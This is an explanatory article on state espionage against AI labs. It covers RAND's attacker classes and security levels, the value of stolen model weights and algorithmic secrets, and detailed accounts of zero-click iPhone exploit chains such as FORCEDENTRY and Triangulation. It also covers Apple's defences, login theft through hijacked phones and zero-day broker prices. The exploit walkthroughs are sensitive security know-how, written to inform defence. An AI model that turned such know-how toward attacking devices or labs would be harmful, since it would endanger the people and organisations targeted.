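# State Espionage Against Technology Companies and the Security of AI Labs: Zero-Click Exploits, Zero-Day Stockpiles and Air-Gap Breaches

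## What states can do and what an AI lab has to protect

State espionage against technology companies is the secret collection of a company's data, designs or plans by a government's intelligence services or people working for them. These services recruit employees, tamper with equipment and break into phones and computers. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have become an obvious target because a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. How exposed they are depends on what the best services can do and how well the companies defend themselves, and outsiders have limited knowledge of both.

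In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a blunt account of both. "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness, contains a list of things that "nation-states (or less advanced actors)" have been able to do, going by what little is public:

- take over any iPhone or Mac they choose without a click by its owner, starting from just a phone number; send deceptive, tailored emails to major technology companies; put keyloggers, which record every keystroke, on employees' devices;
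- find dozens of unknown software flaws a year, which take seven years on average to detect;
- get inside an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and gain direct access to sensitive systems such as nuclear power plants;
- alter Google's source code, hide trapdoors in encryption schemes, compromise hardware supply chains on a large scale, and slip malicious code into updates of software on which top technology companies and the US government depend;
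- steal information through electromagnetic emissions or vibration, and use a computer's noise to work out a password or a player's place on a video game map;
- copy 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and expose the financial details of 110 million customers by way of flaws planted in heating and air-conditioning systems.

He adds that states can also plant spies, seduce or threaten employees, and carry out special forces operations "when things really get hot".

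He thinks the labs have little more than "random startup security". Thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, he writes, with hardly any background checks. He predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He also doubts that any private company could withstand a full Chinese effort on its own. For this he relies on one unnamed security expert, who thought China could probably still steal a model even after a private company ran a complete crash programme on security.

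The words "or less advanced actors" matter because some items on the list don't require a state. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. Aschenbrenner calls the paper the best public resource on the subject. Other items are too broad for individual cases to prove. A case can show that a particular iPhone was hacked on a particular date, but not that "any desired iPhone" could be. The evidence about the labs is weaker still. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared their security to Swiss cheese and said that China downloads their research every night, though he called this an assumption. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) repeats the Swiss cheese comparison and cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI in support.

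### The basic terms, on one phone

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a messaging app that shows pictures. Each picture file lists its own size at the start, and the app sets aside that much memory. If the app does not check that the listed size is correct, a file larger than its listed size will spill into memory that the phone uses for something else. This flaw is a vulnerability, meaning that it lets someone do what the designer meant to forbid. An exploit is the means of using a vulnerability, in this case a picture built so that the spilled data makes the phone carry out an attacker's commands. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the app's maker does not know about it or has not fixed it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with the flaw.

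A security update protects only the people who install it. According to RAND, the breach of the password company LastPass started on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw that an update had fixed more than two years earlier.

The picture alone would not get an attacker far, because phones confine each app to its own compartment. To read the engineer's email, the attacker needs another exploit to break out of that compartment, and perhaps a third to take control of the operating system. Exploits used in sequence like this are called an exploit chain, and fixing the flaw behind any one of them can stop the whole attack. If the app opens pictures on arrival to show a preview, the attack works without the engineer touching anything, and the chain is called a zero-click exploit. The chain usually installs an implant, which is spying software that copies messages or switches on the microphone.

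Now suppose the company keeps its most valuable files behind an air gap, on a computer with no connection to any outside network. The implant on the phone can't reach this computer, however good the exploit chain was. The attacker must get something across the gap, such as a memory stick carried in by an unsuspecting technician, and then get the data back out.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

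The files most worth isolating contain a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. According to RAND, anyone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief might infer the architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, from the weights themselves. The thief can then run the copy without the owner's monitoring or restrictions, while the owner still has the original. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, and points to models from Meta and the French company Mistral. No one has shown that a foreign intelligence service was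 involved in these leaks.

A lab also has to protect its algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report on weights, defines these as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code and others fit in a few sentences, but the longer ones are not necessarily more valuable. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

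Stolen weights are useful at once, but they give the thief only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would have gained a lasting advantage in making models usable, even though the theft would not have given them a model to run.

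The size of the advantage would depend on how long the discovery stays secret. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold saving each year. Aschenbrenner, who assumes about the same rate, writes that well-kept secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. At a threefold saving a year, a factor of 10 takes a little over two years of progress and a factor of 100 a little over four, so his upper figure requires that rivals neither steal the secrets nor catch up through their own discoveries for about four years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some innovations stay exclusive for years and others for weeks.

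Stealing secrets and stealing weights also require different attacks. A hijacked phone on a meeting-room table can pick up a secret that someone says aloud, but it cannot hold terabytes of weights, and in a lab with decent security habits it has no access to the servers that store them. Even the second of RAND's five levels of protection requires a lab to keep weights off laptops and other local devices, but no rule can stop people from knowing the methods they use. The zero-click exploit at the top of Aschenbrenner's list can therefore expose secrets directly, while an attacker after the weights could use it only as a step in a longer operation, for example to get an employee's login. Aschenbrenner wanted secrets protected first because, he argued, the labs were making the decisive discoveries years before they would have the weights that mattered most.

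### Five classes of attack, five levels of protection

"Safe against states" is too vague a standard for checking a lab's security. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attack it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes for algorithmic secrets but pair them with a separate set of protections.

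| Class of operation | People, time and budget | Starting position | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited professional skill; several days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1: likely stops OC1 |
| OC2, professional and opportunistic | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most OC2 operations |
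| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Insiders have far less money and skill | Major infrastructure and no access, or, for insiders, significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops OC3 |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people from several professions; a year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most OC4 operations |
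| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, in a handful of operations | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most OC5 operations |

The classes grade operations, so a single country can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but keep OC5 operations for a few targets. Whether a lab has to prepare for OC5 operations depends on how badly a government wants what the lab has. Aschenbrenner predicts that AI will become the first priority of every intelligence agency, which would make the labs OC5 targets. In 2024 he thought China did not yet give AI that priority, and he called this the "saving grace".

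RAND's wording weakens towards the bottom of the table, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart", and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The single scale also groups different kinds of attacker, such as an angry researcher with a valid login and a criminal syndicate, because stopping either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

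### How large state operations are

RAND offers a few public figures for scale. All are old, and none measures theft from a well-defended company.

The most quoted figure is that US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011. It comes from a classified budget that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013. According to the Washington Post's story on the budget, which also ran as the Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, US doctrine defines offensive operations narrowly, as those that manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or machines. Spying is classed as "exploitation". The 231 therefore probably exclude most of the activity that a company worried about theft would care about, though the definition dates from October 2012, a year after the count, and may not have applied to it.

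The same budget has better figures on spying. A $652 million project code-named GENIE had 21,252 implants in place in 2008 and 68,975 machines with active implants in 2011. With a staff of 1,870, it made full use of only 8,448 of those machines, about one in eight. The NSA evidently found it easier to break into machines than to find people to exploit the access, and it was already introducing an automated system to manage "potentially millions of implants". RAND's mention of plans for millions of implants refers to this expansion, which was an ambition in 2013. The budget contains no evidence that the agency achieved it.

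The figures for other countries are weaker. RAND writes that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. According to Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*, Wray told the House Appropriations Committee in April 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of that staff worked on China. The 175,000 figure follows only if the FBI had about 3,500 cyber staff, and Wray was speaking to the committee that handles the bureau's funding. For North Korea, RAND reports spending of $400 million to $800 million a year, based on a 2015 BBC interview with a defector. Its figure for the US Department of Defense, at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, comes from an article about a budget request.

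These numbers make RAND's estimate of more than 100 OC4 operations a year believable for the United States. They show little about China, the country that worries Aschenbrenner most, except that it has a large workforce.

### How outsiders know anything

Intelligence services do not publish their abilities, so public knowledge depends on accidents and failures. Leaked documents such as Snowden's reveal budgets, staff and plans, but only those of the country that suffered the leak, so the public knows American methods partly from the inside and Chinese or Russian methods mostly from their victims. Captured exploits give analysts working code to take apart, as when the Russian security company Kaspersky found spyware on its own employees' iPhones in the attack known as Triangulation. Once someone has noticed a breach, an official inquiry can compel the company to explain it. Court cases supply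 names, dates and methods for people the police can reach. Aschenbrenner cites the US indictment of a Google employee who copied AI files into a notes app, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them. The copying went unnoticed at first, and Aschenbrenner says the man came under suspicion because he started companies in China.

Such evidence over-represents operations that went wrong for the attacker. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an estimate based only on detected cases would understate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. The argument is sound, but it relies on testimony that outsiders cannot check.

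The public record can also make attacks look more reliable than they are, because failed attempts seldom make the news. The famous cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often similar attacks succeed, especially against a prepared target. A documented break-in proves only that a method worked against one victim at one time, and sets a minimum for what the attacker could do. The lack of reported thefts at AI labs also doesn't settle whether Andreessen's assumption was right, since the public record would look much the same whether nothing had been stolen or the thefts had gone unnoticed.

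## How a phone is taken over without a click

Phones process messages before anyone reads them. When a picture arrives, the messaging app works out what type of file it is and decodes it. A document may include its own font, which the phone also loads. The sender can be a stranger who knows only the phone number. The decoding programs, known as parsers, handle formats that go back decades, and some contain mistakes that nobody noticed in that time.

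In 2016, attacks by customers of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the spyware Pegasus to governments, worked only if the victim tapped a link in a text message. In 2021, Beer and Groß, of Google's security research team Project Zero, described a zero-click exploit, which needs no tap, as a weapon against which "there is no defense", short of not using a device. Phone makers have since added defences that probably make that description too pessimistic, but there is little independent evidence of how well these defences work.

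Once a malicious file has given the attacker control of a parser, the rest of the chain has to defeat the phone's remaining defenses. The first is the sandbox, which confines the parser. The next is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. On recent iPhones, the attacker must also defeat the chip's separate protection for the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory. An attacker who gets past all these defenses can load an implant with access to almost everything on the phone.

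### FORCEDENTRY

FORCEDENTRY, the first zero-click attack on iMessage that outsiders could study in detail, targeted a Saudi activist. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, captured the exploit in 2021 and gave Google a sample.

The attackers got in through a minor convenience feature. Apple wanted the animated pictures called GIFs to repeat endlessly in a chat, so the phone copied each one and changed its loop setting. The function meant to copy the file instead decoded the picture and drew it again. It also ignored the file's ".gif" ending and guessed the format from the contents. A file with that ending could therefore be in any of more than 20 formats, some of them very obscure, and Beer and Groß estimate that this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code to anyone who could send a message.

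NSO's file was a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s that office scanners used to store black-and-white pages in small files. JBIG2 saves space by storing the shape of a letter once and pasting it wherever a similar letter occurs. It can correct small differences between the pasted letter and the real one by combining the two pictures dot by dot, using logical operations such as "and" and "or".

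The flaw was in the parser's counter for the shapes, which could reach about 4.3 billion before it restarted from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. The attackers built the file so that the total ran past this limit and came out small, and the parser reserved too little memory. When it began writing an entry for every shape, it ran past the end of the reserved space. It would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed, but the attackers had arranged the neighbouring memory so that the first stray entries damaged the parser's list of the file's contents, which cut the writing short. The stray entries also changed the recorded size of the page the parser was drawing on. The parser then accepted drawing commands for places far outside the real page, and the attackers could use commands in the file to read and change other parts of the program's memory.

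The attackers still had to calculate where in that memory to find what they wanted. In a web browser they could have used JavaScript, but JBIG2 has no scripting language, and the parser runs through the file only once. NSO's developers instead used JBIG2's logical operations, which can be combined to carry out any calculation a computer can do. They built a small computer from more than 70,000 drawing commands, with its own storage cells and circuits for adding and comparing 64-bit numbers. It searched the phone's memory and prepared the escape from the sandbox.

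To defend against malicious messages, Apple had already built BlastDoor, a tightly restricted sandbox in which the phone was meant to unpack whatever arrived. FORCEDENTRY bypassed BlastDoor because the step that copied GIFs ran outside it, in a different process. Apple fixed the counting flaw in iOS 14.8 on 13 September 2021. A week later, iOS 15 moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor, and in October Apple reduced the number of formats that the old route accepted on phones still running iOS 14.

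Beer and Groß concluded that NSO's abilities rivalled those previously thought to be limited to a handful of states. NSO sells access as a packaged service, so a government with no hackers of its own could use FORCEDENTRY. In RAND's terms, attackers may have far less skill than the exploit would suggest. Beer and Groß also knew that NSO sold similar attacks on Android phones, but Project Zero had no samples. Much more is publicly known about attacks on iPhones than on Android phones, but this does not mean Android is safer.

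### Operation Triangulation

Two years later, the victims were people at Kaspersky whose job is to find spyware. Their colleagues Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) presented the attack chain at a hackers' congress in Hamburg and called it "definitely the most sophisticated attack chain we have ever seen". By then, Kaspersky had reported more than thirty zero-days that attackers were using.

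Triangulation used four zero-days and worked on iPhones up to iOS 16.2. It arrived as an iMessage attachment, which the phone processed without showing the owner anything. The first flaw was in a font-adjustment instruction that only Apple's software supported and that dated from the early 1990s. The attack then ran a program of about 11,000 lines, scrambled to make it unreadable, which exploited a counting error in the kernel to gain access to all of the phone's physical memory.

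The attackers still had to bypass the chip's separate protection of kernel memory, and they did so through a hardware feature that appears in no public documentation. They wrote their data, a destination address and a check value to certain control registers of the chip, and the hardware wrote the data to that address despite the protection. Larin found no mention of these registers in Apple's published source code, the kernel or the files that describe each device's hardware. He worked out that they belonged to the graphics processor, partly because it crashed when he accessed them. Larin and colleagues suspect that the feature was meant for testing or debugging, or that someone left it in by mistake. Hector Martin, a hardware specialist, later recognised the check value as an error-correcting code, which helps explain the feature's purpose.

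How the attackers learned of it is still unknown. Larin considered that Apple might have revealed it by accident in a software release, but he doubted that any firmware sold to the public had ever used it. When The Record asked Apple, a spokesperson sent the release notes for the fix. Of the cases described here, this one best fits RAND's description of OC5 attackers, whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. The fit is uncertain because the attackers could have learned of it from a leaked manual rather than through years of research.

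The attackers also tried to protect their tools. Once it had full control of the phone, the first program deleted its traces and invisibly opened Safari on a web page that checked whether this was the intended victim. Only phones that passed received the rest, including a second, separately written kernel exploit and finally the implant, TriangleDB. It ran only in working memory and disappeared when the phone restarted, so the attackers had to infect the phone again after each restart.

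Kaspersky noticed the attack in early 2023 because the infected phones were on the Wi-Fi at its Moscow headquarters, where the company records network traffic. The phones contacted Apple's message servers, downloaded a few kilobytes and then connected to servers with unfamiliar names. The traffic was encrypted, and existing tools could not copy the full contents of such recent phones, so the investigators examined backups. They found no malicious file, but they did find records of data use by a program that Apple had abandoned years before and that should not have been running.

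The researchers needed months to get hold of the exploit. They tried to intercept the message on a Mac, but this failed for reasons they never discovered. They then routed the traffic of previously infected phones through their own server and waited for the attackers to return. They changed a few bytes of the encrypted attachment on its way to the phone, which made the download fail. The exploit therefore never ran or erased itself, and the key to decrypt it stayed on the phone.

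Few companies could have done this, and even Kaspersky was partly lucky, because monitoring the office Wi-Fi would have missed any data sent over the mobile network. A log entry it published shows the suspicious program sending data that way on 13 September 2022. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, dates the attackers' activity back to at least 2019. If that is right, they went undetected for about four years. A headline in The Stack attributed the exploit to the NSA, but Kaspersky doesn't name an attacker in either of its accounts.

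### Cases from 2025 and 2026

On 29 April 2025, Apple warned a group of iPhone users that they had been targeted with advanced spyware. Two of them, both journalists, let researchers examine their phones. According to Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, one of them, a prominent European journalist who wants to remain anonymous, had been infected in January and early February with Graphite, spyware made by Paragon, through an iMessage zero-click attack that the journalist could not have seen. The other was Ciro Pellegrino, head of the Naples newsroom of the Italian news site Fanpage.it. His phone held traces of the same attacking iMessage account, which Citizen Lab regards as proof of targeting but not of a successful infection. Because each customer of a spyware company normally has its own accounts and servers, Citizen Lab concludes that a single customer targeted both journalists. Apple fixed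 the flaw in iOS 18.3.1, released in February 2025, more than two months before it sent the warning.

Graphite also works on Android. Citizen Lab found it on the Android phones of two Italians, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, with infections between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025. An Italian parliamentary committee acknowledged that the government had used Graphite against both men. The committee could not establish who had targeted Pellegrino's editor, Francesco Cancellato, whom WhatsApp had warned in January. Citizen Lab found nothing on Cancellato's Android phone, but it does not conclude that the phone was clean, because Android's logs are patchy and phones overwrite them. Investigators are therefore more likely to miss an infection on Android than on an iPhone, so the small number of confirmed Android cases is weak evidence of how common such infections are.

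The next attack combined flaws in WhatsApp and Apple software. The first, in WhatsApp's iPhone and Mac apps, could let a stranger make the victim's device fetch and process content from any web address. That content could then exploit a second flaw in ImageIO, the Apple image software that had determined the format of the false GIF in 2021. The Record reported that WhatsApp believes attackers used the two flaws together, although neither company released technical details. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty International described the attack as zero-click and said that WhatsApp was warning people it believed had been targeted in the previous 90 days, according to SC Media. CPO Magazine reported that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, put the number at roughly 200 and did not name the victims or the attacker. WhatsApp released its fixes in late July and early August 2025, according to *WhatsApp fixes security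 flaw in iOS and macOS apps*, by the trade site a&s Adria. Apple fixed its flaw on 20 August, in a version that iTnews' *Zero-click Apple and WhatsApp bug combo used to drop gov spyware* identifies as iOS 18.6.2.

Image parsing was still a weak point in 2026. In the autumn, Apple released iOS 26.7.1 to fix a flaw that Meta had reported in CoreGraphics, the component whose PDF parser FORCEDENTRY had exploited. Apple said that attackers might have used the flaw against specific people on versions before iOS 27. Cybernews' *Apple patches zero-day exploit possibly used in "extremely sophisticated" attacks* notes that Apple did not disclose how the malicious file reached its targets, so it is unclear whether this was a zero-click attack. The same article mentions a separate announcement by the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian civil society group, that at least 14 people in Serbia had been targets of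 zero-click attacks with Pegasus since the start of the year. Nobody has shown that the CoreGraphics flaw was involved in those attacks. On 30 October, the security researcher Costin Raiu reported another round of Apple warnings, which went to users in 110 countries, according to TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026). The spread of the warnings shows how widely these tools are used, but receiving one does not mean that a phone was infected.

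Other attacks need no message. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026) describes an exploit kit that attacks an iPhone when its user opens an infected web page in Safari. It is not strictly a zero-click exploit, since the victim has to visit the page, but the page can be on an ordinary site that attackers have tampered with, so even a careful user can be infected. A suspected Russian espionage group used DarkSword on Ukrainian websites. Customers of the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense used it against people in Turkey and Malaysia, and another group targeted Saudi users with a Snapchat-themed site. The kit combines six flaws, which Apple fixed between July 2025 and February 2026. Attackers exploited three of them as zero-days, according to The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026), while the other three could only work on phones that had not been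 updated.

DarkSword and a similar kit called Coruna also show that these tools have been spreading beyond intelligence services. In September 2025, Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* stated that the only system-level attacks on iPhones Apple had seen in use came from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars and targets very few people. In November 2026, AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* reported that criminals were using government-grade spyware on ordinary people, and that criminals accounted for most of the detections in one security report. That share is probably inflated, because criminals attack more people than states do and hide less carefully. The same month, *New hacking campaign targets iOS and Android devices through zero-click attacks* (Sellers, 2026) described a campaign that used flaws the manufacturers had already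 repaired. An AI company therefore can't assume that such an attack comes from a state.

The record supports a good part of Aschenbrenner's claim that states can take over any iPhone starting from a phone number. A number or an Apple account name is enough to begin an iMessage attack, and the zero-days in Triangulation and Graphite worked even on phones with every available update. But each exploit chain worked only on certain iOS versions, and stopped working once Apple patched one of the flaws it relied on. An intelligence service would need a replacement ready each time that happened to be able to attack any phone at any time. The evidence is thinner for Macs. The WhatsApp and ImageIO flaws affected them too, but the victims described in these cases were phone users.

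### What the defences have achieved

Updates are the cheapest and best-proven protection. They stop a known exploit chain from working on phones that have installed them, and they would have stopped the campaign that Sellers describes. They do not protect against a flaw that the manufacturer has not yet found. Restarting a phone removed the Triangulation implant, but the attackers then sent the exploit again.

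Apple closed the route FORCEDENTRY took around BlastDoor, but other iMessage zero-clicks followed, including Triangulation, Graphite and BLASTPASS. Citizen Lab found BLASTPASS, another Pegasus chain, in September 2023 on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. It used malicious images inside attachments meant for Apple's Wallet app and worked on iOS 16.6, then the latest version. Apple fixed the flaws in iOS 16.6.1. The sandbox may still have made these attacks more expensive to develop, since it adds a barrier to break, but nobody outside the spyware companies can say by how much.

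Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Apple introduced in 2022, is designed to reduce the number of features an attacker can exploit. It blocks most types of message attachment, removes link previews and turns off some of the browser's more complicated functions. As a result, some websites work badly and colleagues can't send certain files. Apple's security team told Citizen Lab that Lockdown Mode would have blocked BLASTPASS. This is plausible given how BLASTPASS arrived, but it is a manufacturer's statement about one attack. It is also hard to judge Lockdown Mode from the number of victims, because few people use it and attackers may have had little reason to try to defeat it.

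Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple announced in September 2025 for the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, targets the memory errors themselves. The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the right tag every time it reads or writes there. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so if a parser writes past the end of its own block, as in FORCEDENTRY, the tags do not match. The chip blocks the write, and the operating system can shut the program down. The phone also changes the tag when it reuses a block, which catches programs that try to use memory they have already released. Other software keeps different kinds of data in separate areas, which makes it harder for an attacker to place something useful next to the flaw.

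The chip designer Arm published memory tagging before Apple built its own version, in 2019, mainly as a way to find mistakes during development. One of its modes reported errors only after a delay, which gives an attacker a moment to act. Apple checks every access immediately and keeps the protection on permanently for the kernel and more than 70 other processes. It also had to stop attackers from working out the tags by measuring tiny differences in the chip's response time, which, according to Apple, published research had shown was possible on Google's Pixel phones. Google offered memory tagging before Apple did, but only to users who join its programme for people at risk, and Apple considers it less effective because Android is not built around it. These are Apple's claims about a competitor, though the research it cites is public.

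Apple's evidence comes from its own attack team, which worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to adapt real exploit chains from earlier attacks to the new protection but could not rebuild any of them, even after replacing the flaws that no longer worked with new ones. It also tried more recent flaws that seemed most likely to survive. This is a more serious test than replaying old attacks, but Apple built the defence, chose the attacks and judged the results. Apple says the protection misses some errors, for example when data spills between parts of the same block. It claims that attacks will become much more expensive, and says that perfect security does not exist.

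In May 2026, Calif, a small security company, showed Apple an attack that took control of the kernel on an M5 Mac with the protection switched on. Its researchers had found the flaws on 25 April, with help from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and had a working exploit by 1 May. Calif believes it was the first public macOS kernel exploit on such hardware. The attack showed that the protection has gaps, but not that a message can take over an iPhone 17. It started from an ordinary user account on the Mac itself, which corresponds to a late stage of an exploit chain on a phone. An attacker who begins with a message still has to get that far, and Apple expects most chains to fail early.

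The CoreGraphics flaw of autumn 2026 let a program write outside its proper memory, which the tags should catch. Apple did not say how many people the attackers had targeted or whether they succeeded, so the case does not show whether the tags work against real attacks. Triangulation beat an earlier hardware protection through another part of the same chip, and Larin and colleagues argue that such protections are useless against a sophisticated attacker as long as chips have features that allow this. "Useless" goes too far, since the attackers needed knowledge that Kaspersky could not explain, but a company would be unwise to rely on the chip alone.

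### What an employee's phone is worth

A hijacked phone exposes more than nearby conversations. According to a description quoted by The Stack, one phone implant could access text messages, contacts, voicemail, location, the microphone and the camera. MITRE's *TriangleDB* (2025) records that the Triangulation implant also copied files and the keychain, where an iPhone stores passwords and other login data. Contacts and private messages would help an intelligence service choose which employee to approach or pressure.

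Lookout, one of the companies that analysed DarkSword, found that the kit collected data within seconds or at most minutes, then removed traces of its activity. A lab that examines a phone weeks later may therefore find nothing and have to decide whether to treat everything on it as stolen.

As soon as Kaspersky suspected an infection, its investigators assumed that the attackers were listening through their phones' microphones and reading their messages, because they did not yet know what the implant could do. They met in person and put their phones in flight mode or sometimes in bags that block radio signals. A lab can do the same for its most sensitive meetings at almost no cost. Leaving phones outside the room is safer, because a phone in flight mode could in principle record the meeting and send the recording later.

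An attacker who wants a lab's model weights would mainly use an employee's phone to get the employee's login, since the weights are not on the phone. Many companies confirm a login by sending a code to the employee's phone or asking the employee to approve it in an app. An attacker who controls the phone can read the code and may be able to approve the login, and the password may be in the phone's keychain. The attacker can also use a phone on the office Wi-Fi to attack other machines if the company trusts devices just because they are on its network.

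Hardware security keys make it much harder to misuse a login. A key is a small device that the employee plugs into a computer and touches to log in. It holds a secret number that never leaves the device, and uses this number to sign a new challenge from the service at each login. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page won't work on the real site. An attacker with the employee's password and complete control of the phone still can't log in from another machine, because the secret number is only on the key.

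A security key no longer protects against a hacked phone if the company keeps the phone as a fallback, such as for resetting an account after someone loses a key. The protection is also weaker if the phone itself acts as the key. Some phones store the secret in a separate chip that an implant can't copy, but an attacker who controls the rest of the phone may be able to use the secret while the owner logs in to something else. A key also doesn't protect accounts that are already open on the phone. If employees read company email and chat there, the implant can read them too, without logging in. To keep phone attacks from reaching its weights, a lab therefore has to require keys without exceptions and allow access only from computers it manages. The attacker will then have to break into one of those computers.

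## How stockpiles of unknown vulnerabilities work

Because manufacturers keep fixing flaws, an intelligence service needs a reserve of zero-days. Governments find them, buy them or get them from allies. Aschenbrenner claims that states find dozens of unknown flaws a year, which take seven years on average to detect. If he is right, these reserves would be large and would shrink slowly. No government has published an inventory. The best public evidence comes from one anonymous supplier, bug reports and a few official figures.

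### From discovery to death

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. Researchers look for flaws by reading the code or by fuzzing, which uses a program to feed the software large numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. The two methods often find different flaws. Spies may also steal code to study. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-day attacks in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes a Chinese-linked campaign against technology companies that may have taken source code and development documents, which could help the thieves find new flaws.

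Many flaws turn out to be useless, such as a memory error in a part of a parser that no incoming file can reach. If a flaw looks usable, writing the exploit usually doesn't take long. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the median time was 22 days, not counting the search for the flaw. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, about one in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

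A stored exploit needs upkeep because an update can rearrange the code around a flaw without removing it, and the exploit then fails until someone adapts it. In a later report on the cost of cyber weapons, RAND found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, so the owner of a phone exploit has to retest it far more often. Code changes can also help the attacker, so Ablon and Bogart advise researchers to recheck flaws they once thought unusable. Other flaws go unused because nobody needs them.

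Using an exploit puts it at risk, since the victim may capture it. This is why the Triangulation attackers checked each phone before sending their later tools. But a flaw can also be exposed or fixed before anyone uses it. Another researcher may report it to the vendor, or post it on a mailing list without realising it is a security problem. A programmer may unknowingly remove it while rewriting the code for other reasons, though the exploit still works on older versions. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in abandoned products "immortal", because no one will fix them.

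### What brokers offer

Governments can also buy exploits from brokers, who pay researchers for them and resell them. Zerodium was among the first brokers to publish a price list, according to *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools*. Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, sells to institutional clients, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. The Russian broker Operation Zero has Russian government agencies among its clients, according to Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*. In 2019, Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, thought this might reflect better Android security. Red Hot Cyber attributes the general rise in prices to stronger demand and to devices that are harder to hack.

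| Date | Broker | Highest advertised offers for phone exploits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million for the iPhone | *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | $3 million for the iPhone | *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million for Android, $2 million for the iPhone | CERT-EU |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million for the iPhone or Android | Paganini |
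| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-click chain, $5 million for Android | TrendAI |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million for any smartphone | *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* |

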